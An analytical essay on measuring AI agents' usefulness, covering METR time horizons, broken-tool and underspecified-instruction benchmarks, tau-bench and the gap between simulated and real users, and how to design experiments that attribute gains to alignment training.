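The gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can be large. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. If GPT-5 had made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80 percent horizon would have been about 44 minutes, so it failed more of the short tasks than a constant rate predicts. METR's fitted curve also gives it about a 24 percent chance on a task four times as long as its 50 percent horizon, where a constant rate would give 6 percent. Both differences would be expected if tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty for a model, as with the easy and hard plans above, although the second depends partly on METR's choice of curve.

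A horizon of 27 hours therefore means that the agent has an even chance of completing tasks of a certain kind that take a skilled person about 27 hours. It doesn't mean that the agent works for 27 hours, or that it can be trusted with every shorter task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reported that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour.

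Time horizons have grown enormously on any estimate, but their exact lengths are uncertain. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the revised collection had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, few tasks remained that the best models couldn't do, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on how the data are analyzed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

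The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would not affect the doubling time because it would multiply every model's horizon by the same number. An error that grows with task length would affect it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

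The same proportional increase in human time can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficulty varies with human time on 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

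### Tasks that need judgment

A program can often check whether code works, but not whether a research question was worth asking. METR's November update therefore included tasks that people had to grade. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring arguments. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, but together they suggest that the models have improved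 rapidly and have only just approached a useful standard.

In its summary of an earlier predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) similarly reported that the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on a more open-ended research task. Planning Maria's trip involves both tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgment, and a 27-hour horizon on the first kind is weak evidence of how well a model would handle the second.

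### Why a long horizon doesn't measure help

METR's human times serve as a ruler for difficulty, and it is easy to mistake them for time saved. Suppose a job takes Maria $T$ hours, the agent gets it right with probability $p$, and she needs $c$ hours to check the result. If it is wrong, she does the whole job herself. On average she saves

$$T - \big(c + (1-p)\,T\big) = pT - c$$

hours. For a ten-hour job at the agent's 50 percent horizon, she gains if checking takes less than five hours and loses if it takes more. She would do better than this if she could repair a flawed plan instead of starting again, and worse if she missed a mistake and found it at the station in Faro. The time horizon contains neither $c$ nor the cost of a missed mistake, because no person works with the agent during the test.

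It also leaves out how people choose and describe their tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures from real use at two developers. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from other benchmark scores, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a horizon measured on tidy tasks doesn't carry over to the work people give agents.

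METR measures how much models help people separately from the time horizon. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) randomly assigned people to work with one of two models and compared what they achieved. The time horizon is good evidence for the first of the four claims about usefulness, that agents complete more long tasks. It cannot be used to show that alignment training caused that progress, because successive models also differ in their pretraining.

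### When the tools stop working

In most of these tasks, an agent can succeed by following a sound plan to the end. Maria's assistant may also have to change its plan halfway, for example when the ferry timetable won't load. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this by breaking tools that the agent needs.

Their benchmark has 327 tasks from online retail and 1,665 tools, each of which turns some kinds of information into others. One tool might take a product and a shop and return whether the product is in stock. The agent can't see the full list of tools. It has to search for them by describing either the information it has or the information it wants, then chain them until it reaches the answer. The shortest solution to each task takes between five and nine different tool calls, and a task takes about 25 turns on average.

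In the harder version, the search returns a substitute for some of the tools that lie on a path to the answer. The substitutes fail in one of three ways:

- **Explicit failure:** the tool returns an error message, such as a notice that the service is unavailable.
- **Implicit failure:** the tool runs but returns something useless. A request for the status of a refund might return "tuna".
- **Misleading tool:** the tool does a related job, such as returning the status of the order instead of the refund.

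Even when tools are blocked, at least one path to the answer always remains. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90 percent of the tasks when no tools were blocked, around 30 percent when only one path remained, and 11.36 percent when that path was the longest one. Agents had particular trouble when a tool failed without an error message. Such failures are more worrying for Maria, because a hotel search that returns rooms for the wrong dates looks as if it has worked.

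However, the fall from 52 to 11 percent overstates how bad GPT-5.4 is at replanning. The remaining path is longer, so even an agent that replanned perfectly would have more chances to err. A fairer baseline would be the agent's score when it is told at the start which tools are broken and can take the long path directly. The gap between that score and the 11 percent would show how much the agent loses by having to notice the failure and recover from it. Language models also generated the tools and the records behind them, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of how agents would perform in real shops.

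### When the instruction leaves things out

PlanBench-XL gives the agent a clear goal and puts obstacles in its way. In other cases, the difficulty is instead that the user hasn't fully worked out the goal. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real exchanges between users and coding agents. In 56 percent of them, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52 percent could have been inferred from the project.

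They call the ability to make such inferences outcome alignment, and built a benchmark, TiGanEval, to test it. In one example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that customers whose payments timed out have usually been charged already, with only the confirmation lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge them twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent has to learn it from the logs rather than by asking.

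The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements that a program can check. The partial instruction covers at most two of the five, and in 39 percent of the tasks it covers none. For comparison, the same agent also gets each task with all five written out. When given the partial instruction, the agent may submit its work up to four times. After each failed attempt, a simulated user describes a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and asks for a correction. The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements, in percent.

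| Model | Full instruction | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, within four submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 |

All eight frontier models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points on the first submission. Part of this drop is again due to compounding, because a submission must meet all five requirements to succeed. Kimi-K3 met 92.2 percent of the individual requirements with the full instruction and 68.8 percent with the partial one. That drop is serious, but much smaller than the one from 75.0 to 21.9 percent on the stricter score, which requires all five. The right score depends on the task. A payment system that charges twice is broken even if it meets the other four requirements, but Maria could accept an itinerary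 that misses one good restaurant.

The agents improved mainly by reacting to complaints. After the first submission, the frontier models fixed between 37 and 59 percent of the problems the user had just reported, but met at most 18 percent of the outstanding requirements before anyone mentioned them. They often fixed the specific case the user reported but still violated the underlying rule. Research tasks were harder than software tasks, partly because running the code tends to reveal an unmet software requirement, while a badly chosen control group produces no error message.

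The system prompt also made a large difference. The frontier models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first submission when the prompt told them to treat the user's words as evidence of what the project needed than when it told them to follow those words literally. This is one more reason to keep the prompt fixed when comparing differently trained models.

Liu and colleagues tested whether three models did better when they had to explore the project and write a plan before acting. GPT-5.6-Luna's full success rate stayed at 3.1 percent, Kimi-K3's fell from 21.9 to 17.2 percent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 25.0 to 21.9 percent. With 64 tasks, those falls amount to three tasks and two, so they could be chance. The share of individual requirements met is more informative. It fell by 11 to 14 points for Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and rose by 4 points for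 GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers ran GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash three times each without a planning phase, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 4.3 points, so falls of 11 points or more are unlikely to be chance.

In the trajectories, the agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote a plan that covered only some of the requirements, and then carried it out, which may explain the result. As tested, the separate planning phase committed the agent to an incomplete understanding of the task before it had seen the evidence that would have corrected it. A planning phase that forced the agent to keep exploring, or to revise the plan when a test contradicted it, might do better.

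## Can simulated users stand in for real people?

In several of the tests described so far, including Laban and colleagues' split conversations and TiGanEval, a language model plays the user. A simulated user costs cents per conversation and can make the same request to any number of agents. But a high score with simulated users is evidence that an agent works well with real people only if the simulated users behave enough like real people.

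### τ-bench

Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It contains 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

In each task, a language model plays a customer and follows a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchanges, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent has tools for reading and changing the shop's records and a written policy under which, for example, only delivered orders can be exchanged. The conversation ends when the customer sends a stop signal.

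A program then checks whether the shop's database matches the one correct end state, in which only the water bottle is returned. It also checks whether the agent's messages contained the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent has to pass both checks. The conversation itself can take any course, which makes the test much more open than a prepared transcript. But an agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm breaks the shop's policy and still passes. Yao and colleagues also had to write every instruction so that only one outcome was correct. Mei therefore knows exactly what she wants from the start, unlike Maria.

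Sierra has extended the benchmark twice. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too. *𝜏³-Bench* (March 2026, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *Τ bench*) added a bank with 698 internal documents and voice calls with simulated callers who interrupt. It also corrected many of the older tasks.

Those corrections were needed, as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) showed that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. In some tasks the agent should refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. Other faults penalize good agents. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added 402 and 306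 dollars to get 708, but failed because the answer key required 1628. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a cleaned version of the airline set, keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks.

The simulated customers also make mistakes, although estimates of how often differ widely. In samples of 50 failed airline conversations, Yao and colleagues blamed the customer for at most 4 percent of the failures. For *τ²-Bench*, two reviewers read each airline conversation and found customer errors in 47 percent, and errors that made success impossible in 13 percent. If the agent fails about half the time, those errors that made success impossible could account for a quarter of its failures. The reviewers checked every turn against four criteria, so their count is probably more accurate for the simulated customers they studied.

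### Replacing the simulated customer with people

Even an error-free simulated customer might not act like a person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

In the first experiment, only the model playing the customer changed. The agent's success rate over all 115 tasks ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of 8.9 points. In Yao and colleagues' original results, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were 3.5 points apart as agents on these tasks. The choice of simulated customer can therefore affect the success rate more than the choice of agent.

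To compare simulated users with people, the study first ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. It grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and selected three tasks from each level. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four of these 18 tasks, with about 40 people in most groups.

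The agent succeeded in 45.2 percent of conversations with US participants and 50.0 percent of conversations with simulated customers on the same 18 tasks, a gap of less than five points. The 67 to 76 percent above isn't comparable because it covers all 115 tasks. The gap was much larger within some groups of tasks. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of people. On the tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60 percent of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0 percent of people.

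Seshadri and colleagues summarize such gaps in a calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|.$$

Here $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose there are three levels:

| Difficulty | Share of conversations | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
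|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.3 | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Easy | 0.3 | 90% | 80% | 10 |

The calibration error is $0.3 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 10 = 15$ points. Yet the average success rates, 54 percent with simulated users and 51 percent with people, differ by only 3 points because the error on hard tasks offsets most of the other errors. The averages alone would make the simulation seem nearly perfect.

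For US participants the calibration error was 15.1 points. Even a perfect simulated user would not get zero, because the difficulty levels were estimated from only five runs per task. An agent that fails a task five times may have been unlucky, so it will tend to do better on the "impossible" tasks when any user, real or simulated, tries them again. If all underlying success rates were equally common, a task with $k$ successes in five runs would have an expected success rate of $(k+1)/7$, and chance alone would produce a calibration error of about 8.6 points. So some of the 15.1 points probably reflects the small number of runs. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60 to 39 percent, since the expected rate at that level is 57 percent, but that level has only three tasks.

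Comparisons between groups don't have this problem, because all groups faced the same tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6 percent of white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The gap between the two dialect groups remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. The groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't show that dialect was the cause. It does show that testing with a single simulated customer can hide a large difference in how well an agent serves different people. The differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

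Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulated users. Some of the human errors probably happened because participants were playing a role. In one task, the participant is told that the customer wants the most expensive skateboard because price means quality. A participant who forgets this will fail the task, but a real customer who believed it would be unlikely to forget. The agent might therefore do better than 45.2 percent with real customers.

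### The User-Sim Index

In a larger study from March 2026, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Xuhui Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customer, covering all 165 τ-bench tasks three times. They then ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

Their User-Sim Index averages six scores, each from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big).$$

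- **$D_1$, communication style:** for example, how long and how polite the messages are.
- **$D_2$, information pattern:** how much the user reveals, and how early.
- **$D_3$, clarification:** how often the user is unsure, asks questions or objects.
- **$D_4$, reaction to errors:** how often the user shows frustration, accuses the agent or tries something else.
- **ECE:** the calibration error, here as a fraction, with difficulty set by the agent's average success across all the simulated users.
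- **Eval:** how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

Each of the four behavioral scores averages the scores of several measurements. Each measurement's score is $100 \times 2\min(M,H)/(M+H)$, where $M$ is the simulated users' value and $H$ is the people's value. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a score of 48.

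DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people, with an index of 76.0. It scored 45.1 for communication style, but between 74 and 89 on the other five parts. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with the others, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100. More capable models were not consistently better at playing the customer. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below GPT-4o mini at 72.1.

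A single index can be misleading because a simulated user may resemble people in some ways but not others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people, but its index was only 60.3 because it talked so differently from people. It would be a reasonable simulated user for estimating how often GPT-5.2 succeeds on these tasks, but a poor one for studying how the agent handles terse customers.

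After each conversation, participants also said whether the agent had completed their task and rated its efficiency and overall quality. These judgments were only weakly related to τ-bench's automatic score. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it scored as passes. The correlation between participants' judgments of success and the automatic score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of efficiency and overall quality were also almost the same for passes and failures.

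When people and the program disagree, either can be wrong. A customer may leave happy without noticing that the agent exchanged the wrong lamp, in which case the program's verdict is better. In other cases the answer key is wrong, or the agent found an acceptable solution that the key doesn't include. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to inspect the disputed conversations along with the database. Until then, a pass on τ-bench isn't good evidence that a participant was satisfied, or vice versa.

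Replacing people's ratings with a model's doesn't solve the problem. Compared with people's ratings, GPT-5.1's were much higher for how human-like the agent was and higher for willingness to use it again, but GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to rate the task as successful.

### Does simulation flatter the agent?

Simulated customers usually make the agent look better than it is with people, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In the study by Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favorable one. One air purifier return shows why. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed just "Daiki Johnson 80273", later added a user name, and couldn't say which order it was. The exchange took eight turns. GPT-4o, given the same instruction,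 answered in full sentences, confirmed the item and the refund method in one message, and finished in three turns.

Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller gap of about five points for US participants, and on the hardest tasks the agent did worse with simulated customers than with real people. The two results are compatible because the studies used different agents and tasks, and the 14-point gap comes from the most favorable of 31 simulated users. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had played their part badly. Keeping those conversations would probably have lowered the human success rate and widened the gap. A reasonable estimate from both studies is that a typical simulated customer adds several points to an agent's success rate on tasks like these. The difference depends on the tasks, the agent and the simulated customer,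 so this estimate can't be used as a general correction.

A simulated customer can lower an agent's score without being more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants do substantially worse with models trained on real users' messages, because these models expose weaknesses that cooperative simulated users hide. But Xuhui Zhou and colleagues found that an agent did worse with all four models they tested, which were trained to simulate users or to sound human, than with people. They attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

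Comparing two agents raises a different problem. Write $S$ for an agent's success rate with simulated users, $H$ for its rate with people, and $b$ for the difference, so that $S = H + b$. For agents A and B,

$$S_A - S_B = (H_A - H_B) + (b_A - b_B).$$

If simulated users inflate both agents' scores equally, the comparison between the agents is still correct. It becomes skewed when they inflate one agent's score more. Suppose alignment training has taught agent A to ask many careful questions. A simulated user answers all of them, while a real person answers three and ignores the rest, so simulation inflates A's score more than B's. Neither study can show how large this effect is, because each had people talk to only one agent.

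### Customers who walk away

Participants in both studies were assigned their goals, so they could get annoyed but had no reason of their own to give up. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, instead used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a payment. Chen gave a language model each conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the customer's actual one.

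The model was quite good at imitating customers who eventually bought, but less good at imitating those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 percent of their messages, compared with only 13.5 percent for simulated ones. Simulated non-buyers also seemed to be weighing the purchase in 40.1 percent of their messages, compared with 21.9 percent for real ones. Where a real customer wrote that they were busy and then went silent, the simulated one was likely to ask about the price. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed the offer 75 percent of the time and real ones 45 percent, so a test with simulated customers would make pushy tactics look more effective than they are.

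A language model classified all of these messages, but it used the same method for the real and simulated ones, and the result held when a different model did the classifying. Planning a holiday differs from a sales conversation, but Maria could also lose patience on the third evening and close the window. An agent tested only with customers who stay would never be marked down for driving her away.

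Instructing the simulated user to act more like a person tends to fix one problem and create another. In Chen's study, telling the model that it could lose interest removed most of the average bias, but the model then portrayed the real buyers as too reluctant. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulated user's politeness, calibration improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and got worse for speakers of Standard American English. When Xuhui Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a trial on 50 tasks.

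Training on real conversations may work better if the data come from the same kind of customer being simulated. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 technical support chats from a telecom company. Sixteen volunteers then compared real and generated conversations without knowing which was which. They could hardly tell a trained model with half a billion parameters from real customers, and they found GPT-4o mini, which had only been given instructions, the least realistic. But when GPT-4o mini was the judge, it rated its own simulated customers as more coherent than the real ones. It may have favored its own writing, but real customers also ramble, and a judge that rewards coherence will prefer simulated customers who don't. Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that adding judges doesn't help if they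 all agree about a distorted conversation.

### Testing the tests

If researchers choose simulated users by their scores on realism tests, those tests need checking too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Hengguang Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately damaged simulated users to see whether the tests would detect the damage.

The researchers started from real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps, games and designs. From each session they extracted a profile of the person's goal, requirements and manner. A language model then used the profile to play that person and replay the session with a new agent. They ran each replay once normally and once with a planted fault. A test counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its measures reliably scored the faulty replays lower than the normal ones.

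They planted ten faults and grouped them by three levels at which a simulated user can be faithful:

| Level | What has to match | Planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of agents | Simulated users put agents in the same order as a reference ranking, such as one from real users | Favoring one agent; staying dissatisfied whatever the agent does |
| Population | Simulated users as a group behave like real users as a group | Approving broken work; stopping too early; stating all requirements at the start |
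| Individual session | Each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents | Pursuing a different goal; dropping requirements; changing writing style; switching language; debugging for the agent |

Of four earlier sets of tests for simulated users, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults, VISTA detected five, and the behavioral part of the User-Sim Index detected none. All four failed to detect simulated users that favored one agent. Some gave simulated users higher scores when they had a fault. For example, when every simulated user in a group approved broken work, even VISTA's best measure scored that group above the group without this fault about 99 percent of the time.

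The User-Sim Index's zero is partly explained by the fact that it was designed for customer service, and measures such as message length can't reveal that a user is pursuing the wrong goal. But it also missed users who stated all their requirements at the start, even though it is supposed to measure such front-loading.

Hengguang Zhou and colleagues built a new set of tests that detected all ten faults. Since they chose both the faults and the tests, this is weaker evidence than detecting ten faults chosen by someone else. The detected differences were also often small. For users who stopped too early, the most sensitive measure scored the damaged replay lower in about 56 percent of pairs, when chance alone would give 50 percent. A cutoff strict enough to reject 95 percent of the replays with individual-level faults would also reject 90 percent of the sound ones. Given many sessions, the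 tests can therefore show that a simulated user is faulty, but they can't reliably identify which sessions are bad.

Population measures can also miss a fault that affects only some of the simulated users. When half of the users in a set approved broken work, the measures did no better than chance at telling that set from an undamaged one. Stopping early improved some population scores because the undamaged simulated users had been writing more messages than real people do, so the two errors partly cancelled, much as errors did in the average success rates above.

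It isn't always clear what counts as a fault, either. In one session, a person who wanted to start a YouTube channel settled on alternate history. In the replay, the simulated user settled on internet mysteries instead. The replay received the top score for keeping the goal on two earlier measures, but the new tests recorded a major change. But the new agent had made its own suggestions, and the real person might have liked one of those too.

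The most useful result for comparing agents comes from Hengguang Zhou and colleagues, who ran six simulated users on 351 real sessions with nine agents. They ranked the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, and compared this with a ranking based on about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent. Of the 36 possible pairs of agents, the simulated user from SimulatorArena put about 30 in the same order as real users did. One based on Claude Sonnet 5 got about 26 right, although it imitated people better, both as a group and individually. With so few agents, the four-pair difference may be luck, but the result gives no reason to assume that the most realistic simulated user ranks agents best.

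Agreement on 30 of 36 comparisons still means that one in six came out backwards, and the mistakes are most likely between agents that rank close together. The reference ranking is also imperfect, because a language model inferred users' satisfaction from their messages. In one replay, the simulated user called two agents' results "perfect", although one agent delivered the logo and banner that the user had requested and the other delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere.

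### What a simulated result can support

Simulated users are good for finding failures. For example, an agent might charge a patient, orderly simulated customer twice. If someone has read the conversation and ruled out a mistake by the customer or in the answer key, the fault is real, and developers can justify fixing it without a trial on real people.

A success rate with simulated users doesn't support a claim about the success rate with people. To support one, researchers need people to attempt at least a sample of the same tasks with the same agent, and should report the results separately for each level of difficulty and each main group of users. They can then use the calibration error to judge whether the simulated rate is usable for the remaining tasks. They should compare that error with the error between two groups of people, which was about 8 points on τ-bench, rather than with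 zero.

If a checkpoint with more alignment training outperforms one with less across several different simulated users, the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one of them. But if all the simulated users are too patient, they may all favor the same checkpoint. People therefore have to try both checkpoints, because testing only one wouldn't reveal whether simulation inflates both scores equally. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to see whether the ranking holds.

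That smaller set can't be very small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two success rates near $p$, each checkpoint needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent conversations. At a success rate of 60 percent, that is about 380 conversations per checkpoint for a ten-point difference and about 1,500 for a five-point difference. Differences smaller than that will often be too expensive to confirm with people, and developers should then claim only that one checkpoint did better in simulation.

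The people in the check should also bring their own goals where possible and be free to leave. A participant paid to plan two weeks in Portugal and Spain will usually finish the plan, even with an assistant that Maria would have abandoned on the second evening.

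## Which comparison would show that the training caused the improvement?

Suppose participants in a trial did better with the newer checkpoint than with the older one. The alignment training may not have caused the improvement, because the higher score has several other possible explanations.

| Rival explanation | Control that rules it out |
|---|---|
| A stronger pretrained model | Start every version from the same checkpoint |
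| More data or compute | Give the comparison version an equal amount of other training |
| A better prompt or scaffold | Use one scaffold throughout, and include a version with a better prompt and no extra training |
| More tokens per answer | Cap the tokens, or compare scores at equal token use |
| Leaked test items | Remove near-duplicates from the training data, write new tasks after training ends, and repeat the training with random rewards |

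### How large the rival effects can be

More data can produce large gains without any change of method. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained tiny agents from scratch on household tasks in which the agent has to ask about missing details. An agent with 10 million parameters completed 5.2 percent of the tasks after training on the smallest set of demonstrations and 67.2 percent after training on the largest. If a new method is introduced along with more data, the data could therefore account for all of the improvement. When Sorokin and colleagues compared two forms of reinforcement learning, they started both from the same checkpoint and gave them equal amounts of practice.

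Prompts matter almost as much. In TiGanEval, rewording the system prompt had a larger effect than most of the training described below. Ettinger and colleagues also cite work in which fixing the prompt template improved a model more than reinforcement learning did. So the comparison needs an arm that changes only the prompt, like the one Wu and colleagues included for CollabLLM, and that prompt must be written carefully.

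Training also changes how much a model writes. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the larger model's average chat reply shrank from 367 to 253 tokens after reinforcement learning and grew to 495 after preference training. Longer answers give a model more room to work through a problem, but LLM judges also tend to prefer them regardless of quality.

To check for leaked test items, developers can repeat the reinforcement learning with random rewards. These can't teach a model to solve problems, so if its test score rises, the training has probably brought out answers it memorized in pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues ran this check on OLMo 3, and scores stayed flat or fell. That result is reassuring about the tests they used, but an agent benchmark would need its own check.

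### The core experiment

All of these controls fit into one experiment. It starts from a single model and produces several versions, or arms:

- a prompt-only arm, with no further training and the best prompt anyone can write for it;
- an ordinary-training arm, with the same amount of data and compute spent on, say, short single-reply tasks;
- an arm with the alignment training in question.

Every arm uses the same scaffold, tools and token limit. The experiment could then estimate the difference in success on new long tasks between the alignment-training arm and the ordinary-training arm. A comparison with the prompt-only arm addresses the more practical question of whether the developer could have achieved the same improvement with a prompt. The trained model should also get the improved prompt, since the effects of training and prompting may overlap.

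Each training arm also needs several runs with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data. Suppose a recipe has no effect, but its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five runs will score about 2.3 points above the average, so a developer who publishes that run and compares it with a single control run will tend to report a false gain. Developers do select checkpoints this way. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, tried several settings at each stage and chose the final OLMo 3 models partly by their average benchmark scores. That is a sensible way to build a model, but a fair experiment would give the control arm as many tries and then compare the best model from each arm on tasks that weren't used to choose them.

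### Does the training help more on long tasks?

A trained model might do better on long tasks only because it does better on everything, for example because it now formats its tool calls correctly. To isolate a long-horizon benefit, one can subtract the gain on short tasks from the gain on long ones:

$$\Delta = (T_{\text{long}} - C_{\text{long}}) - (T_{\text{short}} - C_{\text{short}}).$$

$T$ is the success rate of the trained arm and $C$ that of the control. Here is an example with invented numbers:

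| | Control | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Long tasks | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

The contrast is $20 - 8 = 12$ points. The short and long tasks should come from the same domain and use the same tools, or the contrast will also reflect differences in domain and tools.

Ceiling effects can badly distort this contrast. If success instead rises from 94 to 98 percent on short tasks and from 40 to 55 percent on long ones, the contrast is 11 points, nearly the same as before. But the short-task gain could not have exceeded 6 points, and the training removed two thirds of the failures on short tasks and only a quarter of those on long tasks. Measured in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the gain is 1.14 on short tasks and 0.61 on long ones, so the contrast changes sign. I wouldn't trust a conclusion that depends on the choice of scale. It is better to pick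 short tasks that are hard for reasons other than length, so that the control fails a good share of them. The same problem occurs at the floor, where both arms fail nearly every long task and a real improvement doesn't show.

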